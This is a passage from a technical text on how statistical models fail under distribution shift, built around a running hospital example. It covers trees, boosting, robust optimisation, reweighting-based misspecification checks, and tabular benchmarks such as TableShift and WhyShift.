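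With three levels of splits and unlimited data, the tree has a leaf for each of the eight combinations and is exactly right at every hospital. With two levels, it splits only on the therapist and the writing hand. Splitting on the two hands instead would have given zero excess error with the same number of levels, but the tree splits on the therapist first because neither hand is as informative on its own.

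| Model, with unlimited data | Excess error in training | Excess error under the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares without the product | 0.36 | 2.92 |
| Tree with two levels, built step by step | 0.39 | 3.18 |
| Tree with two levels, splitting on $S_1$ and $S_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Tree with three levels | 0 | 0 |

Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. If every tree has only one split, the sum contains no interactions. With binary inputs, the sum then converges to the least-squares fit, which puts a weight of 0.8 on the therapist. Boosted trees therefore fix this model only if each tree has at least two levels.

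A limit on leaf size can have the same effect as a limit on depth. Among 1,000 training patients, each combination in which $V$ disagrees with $S_1S_2$ has about 25 cases. If the analyst requires at least 50 per leaf, the tree can't make the final split and stays at two levels. Cross-validation would reveal this mistake, because the three-level tree also predicts better at the training hospital. Flexible models have a large advantage here over a linear model without the product, for which improving the validation results meant putting more weight on $V$.

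The advantage shrinks as the informative cases become rarer. If $V$ agreed with the product in 99% of training cases, each of the four rare combinations would have two or three patients among 1,000, too few for most trees to separate. The repaired linear model does better because it uses all the data to estimate one coefficient on the product, though this requires knowing the form of the missing term. Its excess error under the opposite rule would still be only about 0.10.

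Where there are no training cases, the form of the model determines the prediction. In the earlier example, the true curve is $y = x^2$ and the training data lie between 0 and 1. A quadratic model extends the curve perfectly. A large tree fits the training interval almost exactly but predicts about 1 for every case between 1 and 2, which gives a mean squared error of 2.53 there. The straight line is also wrong, but its error on the same interval is only 1.34. An analyst can't tell from good predictions within the training range which of these models will extend correctly.

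### Testing against an adversary

Before adopting a richer model, an analyst may want to check whether the simple model's errors matter. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) distinguish three cases in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. A straight line fitted to a strongly curved function can be far from the best line for a narrower test range, so reweighting may help a lot. Reweighting helps little if the line is always close to the true function, or if it is wrong at only one very rare input, such as a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared without treatment.

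Amortila and colleagues' results qualify the second case. Even if the class contains a model that is close to the truth everywhere, ERM may not select it.

Wen and colleagues use a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which they describe as a game. The learner chooses a model, and an adversary then chooses sample weights from a set $\mathcal W$ to maximise the model's loss. The analyst builds this set from shifts that seem plausible, such as changes in the mix of sexes or age groups. A model is a dominant strategy if it has the lowest loss for every choice of weights, as a correct model always does. Wen and colleagues prove that if a dominant strategy exists, the ordinary unweighted fit is one too, provided that the adversary can move away from equal weights in every direction that $\mathcal W$ contains.

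A practical test is therefore to compare the highest loss the adversary can cause for the unweighted fit and for the solution of the game. If the two differ by more than sampling error, no model in the class is best for all the shifts considered, and weights or a richer class may help.

Suppose the adversary in the running example can raise the share of patients for whom $V$ disagrees with the product from 10% to 50%. The highest excess error is then 1.64 for least squares and 1.00 for the game's solution, which ignores the therapist. The test's warning is correct here. But the adversary can change this share only if the analyst has defined groups by all three inputs at once.

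A dominant strategy may be missing even if the losses are equal. Wen and colleagues consider such cases contrived and found none in their experiments, but the running example contains one. Suppose the adversary can change only the share of right-handers, to anything from 10% to 90%. The excess error of least squares is 0.36 for every share, since handedness does not affect how often the therapist agrees with the product. No model can do better than 0.36 at the original share of 50%, so the two highest losses are equal and the test does not detect that a dominant strategy is missing. Yet with 90% right-handers, another linear model would reduce the excess error from 0.36 to 0.22.

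### Refitting under other weights

Comparing coefficients is more sensitive here. The idea comes from White, who showed that weighted and unweighted least squares should agree, apart from sampling error, if the model is correct and the weights depend only on the inputs. If the analyst weights the training data to contain 90% right-handers and refits, the coefficient on the injured hand rises from 0.30 to 0.79 and the one on the therapist falls from 0.80 to 0.49. With 1,000 patients, both changes are far larger than sampling error.

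Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations*, turn this into a graphical check. For each input, they give most weight to cases near one value of that input, refit the model and record the input's coefficient. They repeat this at each of the input's nine deciles and use bootstrap samples to show the uncertainty. A correct coefficient should stay the same across the deciles, so its plot should be a flat line.

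They applied the check to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high. An ordinary regression gives a single coefficient for both kinds of tract. The coefficient on industrial land use varied the least, but it was not statistically significant.

Buja and colleagues present a flat line as necessary but not sufficient for a correct coefficient. In the running example, the line for the therapist is flat. Giving more weight to Anna's patients or to Ben's leaves the coefficient at exactly 0.8, because among either therapist's patients the product averages 0.8 times $V$. The analyst can see the problem only by varying the weights by one input and checking the coefficients of the others. With 100 inputs, that means checking 9,900 pairs of weighting variable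 and coefficient.

The check should use least squares even if the final model has a penalty. Buja and colleagues show that ridge coefficients are independent of the input distribution only if the true function is linear and the penalty matrix is proportional to the inputs' second-moment matrix, which an ordinary ridge penalty usually is not. In the correct model $Y = S+\varepsilon$ from the section on penalties, ridge gave $S$ and $V$ coefficients of 0.725 and 0.225 at a correlation of 0.9. Weights that remove the correlation would change these to 0.909 and 0, so the check would wrongly indicate misspecification.

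### Tests with unlabelled test data

An analyst who tries many sets of weights will eventually find a difference in the coefficients by chance. Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, avoid this by using only the density ratio, the set of weights that matters for the next environment. They estimate it from the test inputs, fit the model with and without it, and test whether the two sets of coefficients are equal. The test has no power when there is no shift, but it is also less needed then.

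Their simulations include models that omit relevant terms, the kind of error that concerns us most. In one setup, the outcome depends on four correlated normal inputs and two of their products, and each of the five wrong models leaves out at least one of these terms. Across 13 sample sizes from 100 to 3,000, the test rejected these models in only 2 of 65 cases at the 5% level. It did better when the missing term was the square of an input with a large coefficient, rejecting a linear model without that square at seven of the eight largest sample sizes.

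Leaving out the squared term raised the test error from about 1 to 80 or more in most samples, while leaving out both products raised it only to about 3.3. The test also appears too cautious. For the correct model with seven coefficients, the statistic should average about 7, but it averaged 0.27 over the 13 sample sizes. The formula adds the variances of the two fits as if they came from separate samples, although both use the same outcomes. This probably overstates how much their difference varies by chance and makes real differences harder to detect.

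Kato and Kawarazaki suggest using the statistic informally to choose between models. In the simulation with the products, the correct model had the lowest value at 12 of the 13 sample sizes, so the ranking was more useful than the formal test.

They also split two education datasets artificially into training and test data. On data from 376 Californian schools, the test rejected no models. On 5,766 cases from a Tennessee experiment on class size, it rejected the worst of four models in all seven splits. That model had a squared test error of about 5, compared with about 0.1 for the other three. But the test also rejected those three models in 12 of 21 comparisons. Coefficients can change detectably without much effect on predictions, so an analyst should compare predictions before discarding a rejected model.

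### Benchmarks on real data

The calculations show that the failure can be severe, but not how often it occurs, and for years there was little evidence of its frequency. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in the kind of tables that banks and hospitals use, compared with shifts in images and text. Only two of the five tasks in an earlier benchmark, Shifts, were tabular.

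TableShift contains 15 classification tasks and compares standard tabular models with methods designed for robustness. Models that were more accurate on the training distribution also tended to be more accurate on the shifted one. The robust methods could narrow the gap between the two accuracies, but they lowered accuracy on the training distribution. The size of the gap was closely related to changes in how common each outcome was.

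The first finding differs from the running example, where the model with the therapist predicts better in training but much worse under the opposite rule. If most of the 15 tasks had shown such reversals, accuracy in training would have been a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. The second finding resembles the simulations of independence weights, which also improved stability but reduced accuracy on familiar cases.

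Jiashuo Liu and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), examined which kind of shift was responsible. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers natural shifts in five tabular datasets and about 86,000 model configurations. Changes in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs were the most common. Peng Cui, who co-wrote most of the work on independence weights, also co-wrote the WhyShift paper.

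This seriously limits everything that assumes covariate shift. As in the earlier case where nobody recorded which hand was injured, the analyst needs either the missing column or some outcomes from the new hospital.

These benchmarks deal mostly with classification. Wild-Tab, a 2023 benchmark for tabular regression, found that plain ERM rivalled methods designed to generalize to new environments. ERM's errors may still have been large, since the methods could all fail when the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes.

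Newer models may change the ranking. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. They take a whole training table as input and predict new rows without a separate fitting step. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) adapts this approach to tables whose distribution changes over time. Such a model can learn from synthetic examples how relations tend to drift, but it needs data from several periods to identify which ones are drifting in a given table. Records from the first hospital in a single year would not distinguish the therapist's weight from a stable effect.

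### Causal variables or all variables

If unstable variables were the main source of error, leaving them out should help in new environments. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). For 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they selected the variables that plausibly causally influence the outcome. They trained some models on only these variables and others on all available variables, then compared how well the models predicted in the original environment and in new ones.

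Models with all the variables were more accurate than the causal models in every task, in both the original environment and the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more than the causal models' accuracy did between environments. Methods that search for causal or invariant predictors did no better than models with the hand-picked causal variables. Nastl and Hardt checked that the results held up even if they had misclassified some variables.

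A defender of causal variables can reply that their advantage is in the worst case. In the running example, the linear model with the therapist has the lower excess error at every hospital with more than 70% agreement, so a benchmark of ten hospitals with agreement between 75% and 95% would favour it at all ten. At an eleventh hospital with 10% agreement, its excess error would be 2.92, compared with 1 for the model without the therapist. Benchmarks of ordinary differences between states or years may not include a shift this extreme.

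If the causal variables had included all of $S$, a flexible model with enough data would have gained nothing from the other variables in the original environment, since by definition $V$ adds nothing once $S$ is known. A consistent gain there suggests that important causes were missing and the additional variables partly stood in for them, or that some of the additional variables were consequences of the outcome. In both cases the assumptions behind independence weights fail, so the experiment raises doubts about how often the theory applies but doesn't refute it.

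Mild shifts can explain why using all the variables does little harm, but not why the causal models lost just as much accuracy. If the outcome depended on the selected variables in the same way everywhere, a flexible model should have lost less. The relation between the selected variables and the outcome probably changed too, which fits the WhyShift results. An analyst with data like these may gain more from recording a missing cause, or from collecting a few hundred outcomes in the new environment, than from removing the variables that look unstable.
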